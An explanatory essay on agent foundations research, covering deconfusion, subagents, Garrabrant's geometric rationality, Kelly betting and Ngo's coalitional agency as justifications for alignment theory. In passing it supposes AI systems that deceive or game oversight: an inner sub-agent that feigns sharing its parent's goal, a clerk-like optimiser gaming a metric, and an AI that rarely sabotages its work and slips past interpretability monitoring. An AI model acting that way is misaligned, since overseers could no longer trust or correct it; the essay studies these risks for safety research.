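# Deconfusion as a justification for research on subagents and geometric rationality

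## Subagents, geometric rationality and deconfusion explained

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, done for the sake of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal, so both a person and a thermostat count. The standard mathematics treats an agent as a single chooser with one set of beliefs and one set of goals. Some researchers doubt this model and describe an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, or subagents. Others, sometimes the same people, study decision rules that maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. Scott Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this geometric rationality. Engineers can use almost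 none of this work on today's AI systems, but its defenders say that it removes confusion about what agency is and that this clarity will be useful later.

MIRI's first research agenda, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), includes problems such as how an agent should model a realistic world, make decisions, and assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects such seemingly unrelated problems by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her parts may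 work against each other. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, but Demski and Garrabrant think theorists understand Alexei rather well and Emmy hardly at all.

### Deconfusion

Researchers usually justify their work to funders with a theory of change, the steps by which the work is supposed to lead to a desired outcome. These steps are few for a better filter on training data. Someone tests the filter, a company adopts it, and the company's models misbehave less. Researchers in agent foundations can rarely offer such a theory. Nate Soares (2018) says in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that solving problems in agent foundations will not directly show anyone how to build an aligned system. He says the purpose is to clarify ideas such as "alignment" itself, so that later developers can understand the problem they face.

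Soares uses "deconfusion" to mean getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Research can achieve this even if it doesn't produce a method.

His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 could do no better. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor supplied the missing concept that two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over. If eight new items are added to the counting numbers, one can pair the new items with 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8, so the size has not changed. The same concept shows why the subtraction fails. Removing every number above 8 from the counting numbers leaves eight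 numbers, removing all of them leaves none, and removing only the even ones leaves infinitely many, though the removed collections all have the same infinite size. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, as the child's question had assumed it did.

Soares adds that at twenty he could think clearly about infinity without being Cantor's equal, because people can pass clear concepts on to others. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey his understanding of electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few lines that any physicist could learn.

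Soares gives an example of this kind of confusion about AI. Nobody needs to worry that the chess program Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, and part of the reason seems to be that these programs reason about a board and not about reality. But he cannot say what "reasoning about reality" means. It cannot require correct beliefs about physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world while believing that spirits filled the forest. He offers logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, as a partial success. It gives a clue to why people sensibly say "probably" about a theorem, but he says it is not a full answer.

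It is a separate claim that clearer concepts of agency will make AI systems safer. Soares concedes that, for now, people have to judge the progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. Critics would like to see theoretical results used to predict, inspect or train an actual neural network.

### Agents made of agents

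A subagent is a part of an agent that can sensibly be described as having its own beliefs or goals. Suppose someone has an unfinished tax return and a new video game. Part of them wants to finish the return and part of them wants to play. The part that wants to play also has beliefs, such as that the form will only take twenty minutes and that the deadline is a week away, and it bargains by proposing to play one level before doing the form. A single ranking of options might describe what the person ends up doing, but it would leave out the bargaining.

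Alignment researchers worry about the version Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which an agent that wants to save the world decides it needs money and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent then proposes plans that look purely profitable but would destroy the world for a little more profit. Such a sub-agent can also arise unintentionally. When a system searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain agents, it may find one, and that agent will have a reason to appear to share the system's goal. Demski and Garrabrant call the task of preventing this "subsystem alignment".

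Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) is a lightly edited conversation in which he explains his research to Claude, Anthropic's language model. He starts from the fact that agents often consist of other agents, as a state consists of its citizens and a corporation of its departments. To tell a "superagent" from a mere crowd, he borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether ascribing beliefs and desires to the collective helps predict what it will do. It often does for a corporation, but not for shoppers in a mall. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

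He claims that nobody has a good mathematical formalism for such systems. A good one, he says, must represent parts and wholes as the same type of object, and it must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. The objects must also be agents, in the sense that they somehow represent intentions.

The demand for a single type is the one that rules out most existing theories. Suppose a theory starts with agents whose vote produces a contract. A contract is not an agent. It has no beliefs and cannot vote as a member of a larger group, so the theory cannot be applied again at the next level. If the outcome were itself an agent, the same equations would cover a department, the firm that contains it and the cartel that contains the firm. Kulveit calls a theory with this property scale-free. He thinks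 Garrabrant's earlier Cartesian Frames, a formalism for agents and their choices, goes roughly in the right direction but suits actions better than beliefs and goals. He has more sympathy for active inference, a theory from neuroscience that expresses nearly everything about an agent, including its goals, as some kind of belief.

Kulveit's model for success is game theory. Before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others, knowledge about conflict and cooperation was scattered across books on war, gambling and ethics, and few would have expected mathematics to help. He hopes for a similar breakthrough here, ideally one precise enough to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He also suggests that one might think of a trained AI system as containing a part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and ask how the two change each other over further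 training. In the conversation, he offers this as a way of picturing the system and gives no measurements for it.

Garrabrant's interest is narrower and more practical. He wants a rule that lets an agent decide on behalf of parts that disagree, without giving everything to the strongest part.

### The geometric expectation

Give the two subagents from the tax evening one free hour. Let x be the fraction that goes to the game, so that 1 − x goes to the form. The part that wants to play gets utility 10x, and the part that wants to work gets 1 − x. (Utility is a number that represents how well an outcome satisfies an agent's preferences.)

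The obvious rule is to add 10x and 1 − x. The sum, 1 + 9x, is greatest at x = 1, so the game gets the whole hour. Multiplying them instead gives 10x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and greatest at x = 1/2, so each part gets thirty minutes.

The factor of 10 determined where the sum was greatest but had no effect on where the product was greatest. If 10x is replaced by 1000x, the product becomes a hundred times larger everywhere, but its peak stays at one half. If 10x is replaced by x/2, the product's peak still does not move, but the sum becomes 1 − x/2, which is greatest at x = 0, with the whole hour spent on the form. The scale of a utility function carries no information about the agent, because multiplying the function by any positive number leaves it representing the same preferences. A rule that adds utilities across parts therefore needs an exchange rate between them, which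 the preferences alone do not supply.

The general form of the rule uses the geometric expectation. An ordinary, or arithmetic, expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G = exp(p₁ ln f₁ + p₂ ln f₂ + … + pₙ ln fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the values and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. For two equally likely values of 1 and 9, the arithmetic expectation is 5 and the geometric expectation is 3. For 0 and 10, the arithmetic expectation is still 5 but the geometric expectation is 0, so a single party left with nothing makes the whole score zero. Because the exponential function always increases, whatever maximises the geometric expectation also maximises the expected logarithm. The probabilities can also serve as shares of power. If the part that wants to work has two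 thirds of the power and the part that wants to play has one third, the best split of an hour is forty minutes of work and twenty of play.

Economists know the rule as the Nash bargaining solution, after John Nash, and their version specifies something missing here, the zero point of each utility. Rescaling a utility doesn't change which option has the greatest product, but moving its zero can. Add 10 to the utility of the part that wants to play, making it 10x + 10, and the product becomes 10(1 + x)(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 0. The game then gets no time, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash sets each party's zero at what it would get if talks broke down, and multiplies the gains above that level. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), a step-by-step restatement of Garrabrant's ideas, notes that if a deal leaves both parties worse off than no deal, the two losses multiply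 to a positive number, so one has to exclude such deals beforehand. Two firms can usually say what they would get without a deal, but it is much less clear what a person's wish to play games would get without one.

### Bets, possible selves and boundaries

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight essays that he began to publish in November of that year, uses the name for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of "natural features (of the world or the self)". Nash bargaining is one of them. The others are Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, arguably, Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. (Applied to probability distributions, and rescaled so that the result sums to one, the weighted geometric mean goes by the name of logarithmic pooling.)

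Kelly betting is a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a bet. With a 60% chance of winning at even odds, the Kelly stake is 20%, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time. If they start with $100, their expected wealth after ten such bets is about $619, but they have only about a six in a thousand chance of winning every bet, and otherwise they are broke. This long-run result is the usual argument for Kelly betting.

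Garrabrant gives a different argument in the sequence's essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*. Before the coin lands, there are two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and both have an interest in the decision. If each controls a share of the $100 proportional to its probability, the heads-self bets $60 on heads and the tails-self bets $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. This argument doesn't depend on long-run results, so it applies even to someone who bets only once.

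A result in the same essay may be the most suggestive in the sequence for a theory of subagents. A second bettor, also with $100, gives heads only a 10% chance. A third has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. They all follow the Kelly rule, and the coin comes up heads.

| Bettor | Money | Chance of heads | Bet | Money after heads | Next bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | $24 on heads |
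| Second | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | $16 on tails |
| First and second together | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |
| Third | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |

The bottom two rows agree throughout, so the first two bettors together behave exactly like one bettor with their combined money and averaged beliefs. When heads comes up, money moves from the second bettor to the first until the first has six times as much as the second. Bayes' rule shifts the third bettor's trust between them to exactly the same ratio. If all three had maximised expected wealth instead, the first two bettors' stakes would have cancelled out, while the third would have staked $200 on tails. For this one kind of problem, then, the Kelly rule makes the whole the same type of object as its parts, as Kulveit asks.

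It is doubtful how far this extends. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* considers two societies that each decide by multiplying their members' gains, and lets them bargain with each other. Each society then subtracts the score it would have had without the deal from its own product. Unless those fallback scores are zero, the result no longer equals a single product over all the members, so it matters again how the members are grouped into societies.

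Garrabrant encounters the problem of boundaries himself in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an essay on Thompson sampling. An agent following this rule acts while still learning, taking each action with the probability that it is the best one. Suppose a hypothesis falsely predicts that wolves will eat anyone who opens the left-hand door. An agent that maximises expected reward and gives this hypothesis enough credence never opens the door, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. A Thompson sampler occasionally opens it, and Garrabrant sketches a proof that its probability of acting correctly tends to 1 if it initially gave the true hypothesis some probability.

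The rule takes an arithmetic mean (AM) within each hypothesis, to find the best action under that hypothesis, and a geometric mean (GM) across hypotheses, so that each gets its share of influence. Nash bargaining has the same structure, with people in place of hypotheses. Garrabrant calls the line between the two the AM-GM boundary. Parts clustered together inside the boundary may exploit one another for the sake of a larger total, but parts separated by it each keep their share. If the clusters are too large, a single part can take over, and if they are too small, the agent may never really maximise anything. Garrabrant says that the right place for the boundary depends on context, and that he is only offering a language for the question. The geometric rule therefore describes how to treat subagents only once someone has decided what the subagents are.

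### The independence axiom and the coin

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms acts as an expected utility maximiser, meaning that it ranks gambles by the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of their outcomes. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options or hold them equally good. A committee that moves only when every member agrees can have incomplete preferences, because it may neither rank two options nor treat them as equal. Geometric rationality keeps completeness but gives up another axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them.

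Geometric rationality violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose option A gives two parties utilities of 1 and 0, and option B gives them 0 and 1. If a fair coin decides between A and B, each party has an expected utility of 0.5. A geometric chooser maximises the product of the parties' expected utilities, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for the coin toss. It is therefore indifferent between A and B but strictly prefers the coin toss to both. Under independence, a chooser that is indifferent between A and B must stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with A. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives the coin toss, so the chooser would have to be indifferent between A and the coin toss, but it prefers the coin toss. No expected utility maximiser would strictly prefer the coin toss to both options, because the expected utility of a gamble is an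 average of the utilities of its outcomes and can't exceed the highest of them.

The coin flip's score depends on the order of operations. The rule averages over the flip separately for each party, then multiplies the averages together. If it multiplied across the parties within each outcome first, the coin flip would score zero like the other options. In effect, a fair chance counts in the coin flip's favor, even though someone still ends up with nothing after the flip.

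Garrabrant accepts this consequence and illustrates it with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who decide as one agent where to live. In a version with invented numbers, Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 2 to each, and California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston, because the product of their utilities is 4 there and 3 in Atlanta. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. They will go there if he gets it, and must decide in advance where to go if he does not. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of about 18. With Boston, the figures are 2 and 8.4, for a product of 16.8, so they now choose Atlanta. Bob will probably get California, where he does very well, so Alice gets her way if they don't go there. The chance of California has reversed their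 preference between two other cities, which independence forbids. Garrabrant sees the reversal as a concern for fairness, while an orthodox decision theorist would consider it a mistake.

Kelly betting does not violate independence by itself, since a Kelly bettor can be described as an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Independence is violated when the geometric average runs over several parties and the chooser may randomise between them. In the last essay of the sequence, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant says that there is nothing wrong with having a utility function, but he denies that rationality requires one. Decision theorists object to dropping the independence axiom, and their best-known objection is that such an agent will pay to undo its own plans. Garrabrant does not claim to have a finished alternative. He writes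 in the same essay that he does not "have the math", and he lists the origin of the zero points among the flaws that he had passed over.

### Ngo's coalitions

In 2025, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, took up Garrabrant's rejection of independence as part of a plan to develop a scale-free theory of intelligent agency. The theory would cover both how an agent understands the world and how it acts on it. His proposal, coalitional agency, is to describe an intelligent agent as a coalition of cooperating and competing subagents, which are themselves made up of smaller subagents.

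He begins with what happens when expected utility maximisers merge. John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, if the merged agent is also an expected utility maximiser, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Depending on the weights, the merged agent gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or does not care who gets it, so that even a tiny bribe will sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, and whoever loses has an incentive to back out.

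One can object that if Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, as the example assumes, she should welcome a deal that gives all the cake to whichever of them takes fewer resources to supply, as long as she expects more cake from it on average. Ngo grants this for ideal bargainers, but answers that real ones would lie about the resources needed to supply them, and would defect once they learned that they would get no cake. The case against plain averaging then rests on the fact that nobody can directly observe another party's utilities, rather than on the arithmetic of cake.

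Ngo therefore wants subagents to bargain over an incentive-compatible procedure for making decisions, meaning one that each party does best by following honestly. "I cut, you choose" is a familiar example. But a procedure has no beliefs or goals, so it is the kind of contract that Kulveit complained about.

To explain how subagents could form a single agent, Ngo starts again from active inference. On that theory, a brain constantly predicts its own inputs, and a goal is a prediction so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. Ngo treats a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. Active inference settles disagreements between clusters by a weighted average, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. He would replace the average with a prediction market for what the agent will observe, an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and a vote on what to value.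 His coalitional agency hypothesis is that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would, in many cases, also settle on something like this arrangement. One could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the outcome of the vote its goals, which would make the coalition an agent like its parts. Ngo has not proved the hypothesis, and he describes the work so far as vague and tentative.

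## The case for clarifying agency first

Research on subagents is still at this early stage, but its defenders think it should come before most attempts to make particular AI systems safe, or at least alongside them. Soares gave the fullest argument for this order on behalf of MIRI in 2018. His argument is about agency in general, including subagents, and has four steps.

1. A smarter-than-human AI would apply enormous optimising power to real problems, and the greater that power is, the more precisely its developers have to aim it.
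2. Today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too vague for such precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a great deal about safety.
3. Developers can build such an AI without better concepts.
4. Someone therefore has to supply the concepts beforehand, because the work of building AI will not produce them by itself.

Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores best on some criterion, and aiming means getting the system to use the criterion its developers intended. A slightly wrong criterion does little harm while the search is weak, but it can do more when the search is strong. For example, if a manager tells a clerk to reduce the number of complaints, the clerk will probably answer letters faster, but a far more resourceful clerk might disconnect the telephones so that customers can't call to complain.

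Soares's evidence that today's concepts are vague is mostly that he would have to take care not to talk nonsense if pressed to explain "optimisation" or "aiming". That is weak evidence on its own, since engineers build safe bridges without being able to define a cause. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the closing essay of *Embedded Agency*, gives a better argument. The standard concepts of agency stop working when applied to an agent in Emmy's position, and every real AI is in that position. According to *Deconfusion*, an entry in an agent foundations wiki, researchers in the field have strong intuitions that certain mathematical objects should be definable, but cannot define them. Kulveit's single type of object for parts and wholes is a good example.

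For the third step, Soares points to evolution, which produced human brains with no model of what it was doing. Its aim was also poor. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the brains it produced pursue things that merely correlated with spreading genes in the past, so people eat ice cream and use birth control. He fears that gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numbers to improve its score, could likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers trained it for. This step has held up best of the four. Developers now train language models that plan and write software, but they have no agreed definition of what it would mean for such a model to have a goal.

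The last step is harder to defend because it does not follow from the one before. People who can build AI without understanding a concept may still come to understand it along the way. MIRI says only that this seems unlikely to happen by default. Soares also argues for starting early because some confusions cannot be resolved until others have been. If that is right, a thousand researchers who join in the final year cannot make up for ten missing years. He also thinks the alignment problem may look much easier once somebody can state it precisely.

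Even if all four steps are sound, they show that the work is needed, but not that anyone can do it. For that, Soares relies on MIRI's record, which includes logical induction and new theories of how an agent should make decisions. He admits that most people outside MIRI would consider its current work of only academic interest.

### What the confusion is about

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects statements by MIRI researchers about why confusion matters. These researchers agree on less than their critics tend to assume.

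Abram Demski wrote in 2018 that he does not believe there is a true rationality, a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence out in the world. He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about what people are describing when they use words like "agency" and "intelligence", and he finds safety work "fairly hopeless" while that confusion lasts. Showing that no perfect law of thought exists would therefore not refute him.

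Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2016 that any technique people can adapt for a safe AI will probably have a very simple core. It might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think it obvious. He compares it with causal models, a simple idea around which Judea Pearl built complicated proofs. He expects that the complicated parts will not carry over to real AI systems, and that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. By this standard, the valuable part of Garrabrant's sequence would be the rule of averaging within a group and multiplying across groups, and few of the results around it would matter much.

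This makes the work hard for outsiders to judge, since the best results look trivial afterwards. Soares complains in a footnote that no AI journal or conference he knows of wants a paper reporting that researchers used to be confused about one thing and can now say another, when the new statement usually sounds obviously true.

In a 2017 comment that Rice and Manheim reprint, Soares expects solutions to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. A basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently, should help people understand the first very capable systems, and so make it easier to deal with deception, unstable goals and problems nobody has thought of yet. In *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI likewise declines to link each puzzle directly to a particular accident. It does not expect a future AI to be written in second-order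 logic, or to do harm by being "too Bayesian". This is honest, but a general improvement in understanding is harder for a sceptic to assess than a chain of specific claims, which can be checked one at a time.

### The rocket and the cannonball

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but not Newton's physics. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot who wants to reach the Moon should point the craft at it and adjust course on the way up. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She tells him that a rocket aimed this way will not reach the Moon, and that nobody knows how to plot a path that would get it there.

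Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

A reader who knows Newton's laws can solve her problem in a few lines. Ignore the air, and let the ball leave the cannon horizontally at speed v, just above a perfect sphere of radius R. In a short time t it moves a distance vt sideways and falls by gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Over the same distance the ground curves away by about (vt)²/2R. The ball gets no closer to the ground if the two amounts are equal, which requires

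v² = gR

For the Earth, v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. No cannon can fire a ball that fast, but the answer removes a confusion by showing that an object in orbit is falling and keeps missing the ground. The Moon is therefore falling too, and gravity will bend the path of anything that people send towards it. Alfonso's plan of pointing and steering left this out.

Beth also favours idealised mathematics because it lets people make claims about a design that are precise enough for others to refute. When she criticises a vague but detailed design, its inventor replies that his rocket will not have that problem. Garrabrant's rule is precise in the way she wants, so one can show where it fails, as with the two bargaining societies.

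The dialogue explains a view without giving evidence for it. Readers already know that Newtonian mechanics exists and that Alfonso lacks it, but nobody knows whether there is a comparable theory of agency to find. Beth also concedes that the cannonball problem might turn out not to matter.

The real history of spaceflight supports her only in part. In January 1959, some 270 years after Newton published his laws, the Soviet Union launched Luna 1 at the Moon and missed by about 6,000 kilometres because the rocket's engine burned for the wrong length of time. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* contains a related objection, that Newton's mechanics and the study of spacecraft trajectories that began in the 1930s were useful but left many other problems unsolved. The Soviet Union also lost only a probe in the failed attempt, and Luna 2 hit the Moon eight months later.

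### When practice came first

Soares argues from the history of science that individuals often have mostly correct intuitions for a long time, but their field begins to grow quickly only when somebody turns those intuitions into something others can learn. Besides Faraday and Maxwell, his main example is Archimedes, who did useful work in what is now calculus nearly two thousand years before anyone could teach it as a method.

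Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola by imagining thin slices of it weighed on a balance, then proved the result by a separate argument. Each new shape needed fresh ingenuity. In the seventeenth century Newton and Leibniz supplied general rules, which let a competent student find areas that had once required someone of Archimedes' ability. Up to this point, the history fits the case for clarifying agency first.

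But the calculus of Newton and Leibniz was itself confused. To find the slope of x², one lets x grow by a tiny amount o, divides the change in x² by o to get 2x + o, and then drops the o. The amount has to differ from zero for the division and equal zero afterwards. In 1734 George Berkeley mocked such increments as "ghosts of departed quantities", and mathematicians had no good answer until Augustin-Louis Cauchy rebuilt the subject on limits in the 1820s. Soares counts Cauchy's work as deconfusion too. Before then, Alexis Clairaut and his helpers used the confused version to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March. People can evidently make very good predictions with a concept they cannot explain coherently, as long as it comes with rules that give right answers.

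Electricity is a mixed case. Soares describes Maxwell compressing Faraday's notebooks into three lines, but Maxwell's 1865 paper contained twenty equations. Oliver Heaviside and others reduced them to the familiar four in the 1880s, about fifty years after Faraday discovered induction in 1831. Telegraph companies had been sending messages over land since the late 1830s without this theory, and they urgently needed theory only when they tried to cross the Atlantic. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the delay in a long undersea cable grows with the square of its length, and he recommended weak currents and very sensitive receivers. The Atlantic cable company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the calculation. When signals on the 1858 cable were faint, he applied about 2,000 volts, and the cable, already in poor condition, failed within weeks. The company's successors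 laid a lasting cable in 1866 and used Thomson's methods.

Steam engines are the best counterexample to Soares's argument. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not ask what limits the work that any engine can get out of heat until 1824. In modern terms, his answer is that the fraction of heat turned into work cannot exceed 1 − C/H, where H and C are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold parts. With steam at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, no design can turn more than a third of the heat into work. Carnot reached his conclusion while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid, which Thomson and Rudolf Clausius corrected around 1850. Engineers built steam engines for over a century without the concept, and Carnot got both his question and his reason for asking it from their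 work. The last step of Soares's argument says that one should not count on practice leading to theory in this way.

Nineteenth-century boilers also exploded and killed thousands of people. Manufacturers learned from the wreckage, and insurers and governments began to inspect boilers. No single explosion ended steam engineering, so engineers could keep improving boilers.

Soares can accept all this if, unlike with steam engines, a badly aimed AI might leave no chance to try again or might hide its faults until it is too late. In that case, it makes sense to want researchers to know how to aim the first highly capable optimisers they find, as he does. If early failures are visible and survivable, practice can come first and theory can follow. The history of science cannot settle which of these holds for AI, so the analogies support the argument less than their prominence suggests.

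Soares also supports some practical work. In the same essay, he announces that MIRI has begun writing software to test its intuitions, and he welcomes progress in machine learning as a source of ideas for theorists. But he rejects improving the robustness of current systems bit by bit, because he expects that an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

### Four different arguments

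People who defend this research often shift between justifications. Rice and Manheim distinguish four, writing about "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for a programme that largely coincides with its agent foundations work.

| Argument | What the research is supposed to provide |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for AI safety, with no claim that it matters more than other work |
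| Deconfusion | Enough clarity about agency to notice, explain and fix safety problems, with or without a finished theory |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any given AI will do, however its developers made it |

Every argument except incidental utility includes the claim that aligning a smarter-than-human AI is hopeless without the research. Precise specification and prediction are more demanding versions of deconfusion because they require a precise theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if one can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on it. For example, a theory of individual preferences would be precise if economists could use it to reason reliably about the behaviour of a market, and from there about inflation. A loose analogy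 that works for one market but can't support any further theory would be imprecise.

The distinction between building and predicting, which comes from Demski, depends on which advanced AI systems people must be able to understand and predict well enough. Building by precise specification needs a theory that makes this possible for at least one system, and the theory's users can choose which one to build. Prediction needs it to be possible for every system, including those that other people have trained by methods nobody understands.

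Rice and Manheim also say that the research deserves priority if AI safety matters, if safety work on ordinary machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and if at least one of three routes from theory to safety is open: through an imprecise theory, through building, or through prediction. Critics mostly attack the routes, doubting that a precise theory exists or that anyone could apply it. But the condition about machine learning matters just as much, and no theorem about subagents bears on it, so even completing Ngo's theory would not show that it should have come first.

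Incidental utility may be enough to justify a small grant or one person's career in research on subagents. Garrabrant's sequence needs little more justification than that, since it offers only techniques and a vocabulary. Kulveit makes a stronger claim when he calls the missing formalism critical for AI alignment. To support it, he needs the deconfusion argument, and in particular the claim that people cannot do the job with the concepts they have. He does not need the argument from precise specification, because game theory, his model of success, changed how people think about conflict without giving anyone a design for a player.

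Researchers on subagents only occasionally make the precise specification argument. The geometric rule is definite enough to program, and some people have proposed training AIs to have incomplete preferences, but neither Garrabrant nor Ngo has set out to build an AI from subagents.

Finding subagents in a network that someone else has trained requires prediction. Rice and Manheim could not find a MIRI researcher who had made this argument, but they did find John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, one could compute everything from the underlying laws of physics without statistical mechanics, but in practice physicists use it to get from molecules to the pressure of a gas. Ngo's plan also relies on this argument, so his version of research on subagents has a more ambitious aim than MIRI's researchers had claimed for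 their own work.

### Ngo's four steps

Ngo's plan is the most explicit account of how a theory of subagents could make AI safer. He would first state the scale-free theory mathematically, then search the weights and activations of neural networks for the patterns it predicts. (Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes from them as it handles a particular input.) Next, he would work out what behaviour goes with each subagent and map the motivations of the most advanced systems. Finally, he would monitor which subagents are active, to detect lies and other anomalies.

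Ngo names some tests for the theory. It should account for the Waluigi effect, a supposed tendency of language models that have learned to play one character to flip into its opposite. It should make new predictions about how AI systems behave. And it should solve the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either five dollars or ten and chooses by proving things about its own actions. Suppose the agent proves the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and therefore takes the five. That choice makes the statement true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. In Ngo's version, one subagent calculates the value of taking five and another the value of taking ten, and the whole agent chooses well only if the two reason about each other in the right way. He hopes a theory of subagents will specify how they should do this.

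Ngo compares the search to a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for finding something like beliefs inside a language model. They gave the model a statement and its negation, and looked for a way to read two numbers, p and q, off its activations so that p + q was close to 1 and the two were not both close to one half. Probabilities for a statement and its negation ought to behave like this, so the method needs no human to label which statements are true. However, the pattern does not identify beliefs uniquely, because a feature that tracks what some character in the text believes would fit equally well.

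The analogy shows that a theory of subagents would have to predict a pattern definite enough to search for. Burns and colleagues could look for a specific equation because probability theory supplied one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a theory of subagents predicted that a network combines two equally weighted parts by logarithmic pooling. If one part assigns an answer a 99% probability and the other assigns it 50%, the network should assign it about 91%. Ordinary averaging would give 74.5%. An experimenter could tell the two rules apart, but only after finding a way to measure each part separately. Ngo's markets, auctions and votes have not yet produced a pattern of this kind.

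Today's networks may also be too messy to contain neat subagents. A defender can answer that if capable agents tend towards this structure, it should become clearer as systems improve. The theory would then work best on the systems people have most reason to fear. This is a hope about future networks, so the evidence from existing ones has to be assessed separately.

The maps would be hierarchical. Ngo imagines that knowing which top-level subagents are active might let someone predict 80% of the variance in an AI's choices, and that knowing the subagents of those subagents might account for 80% of the remainder. Two levels would then cover 96%, and three 99.2%. These figures are only examples of how explanations would improve as people put in more effort, which is what he likes about the plan.

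High average accuracy may not be reassuring if the danger lies in rare events. If an AI sabotages its work once in a hundred thousand runs, a map that misses every such case can still explain almost all of the variance in its choices. Ngo concedes that low-level subagents might combine to produce behaviour that looks very surprising at a higher level. But he thinks that even an AI well above human intelligence would find it hard to contort its own thinking on purpose, and that in any case it makes sense to solve the average case before the worst one. He therefore needs only a theory that usually works on the systems that companies actually train, rather than the full prediction argument, which covers every possible AI.

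### Research that would go on regardless

When Ngo published the plan, he was working only on the theory. He said he would work on it even if he expected the search, the maps and the monitoring all to fail, because he has a strong rule of thumb that pursuing fundamental knowledge is good. It seems rather silly to him to start from an ambitious goal and reason backward to why a fundamental advance would serve it. He wrote down the steps because people kept asking how his theory would help with alignment.

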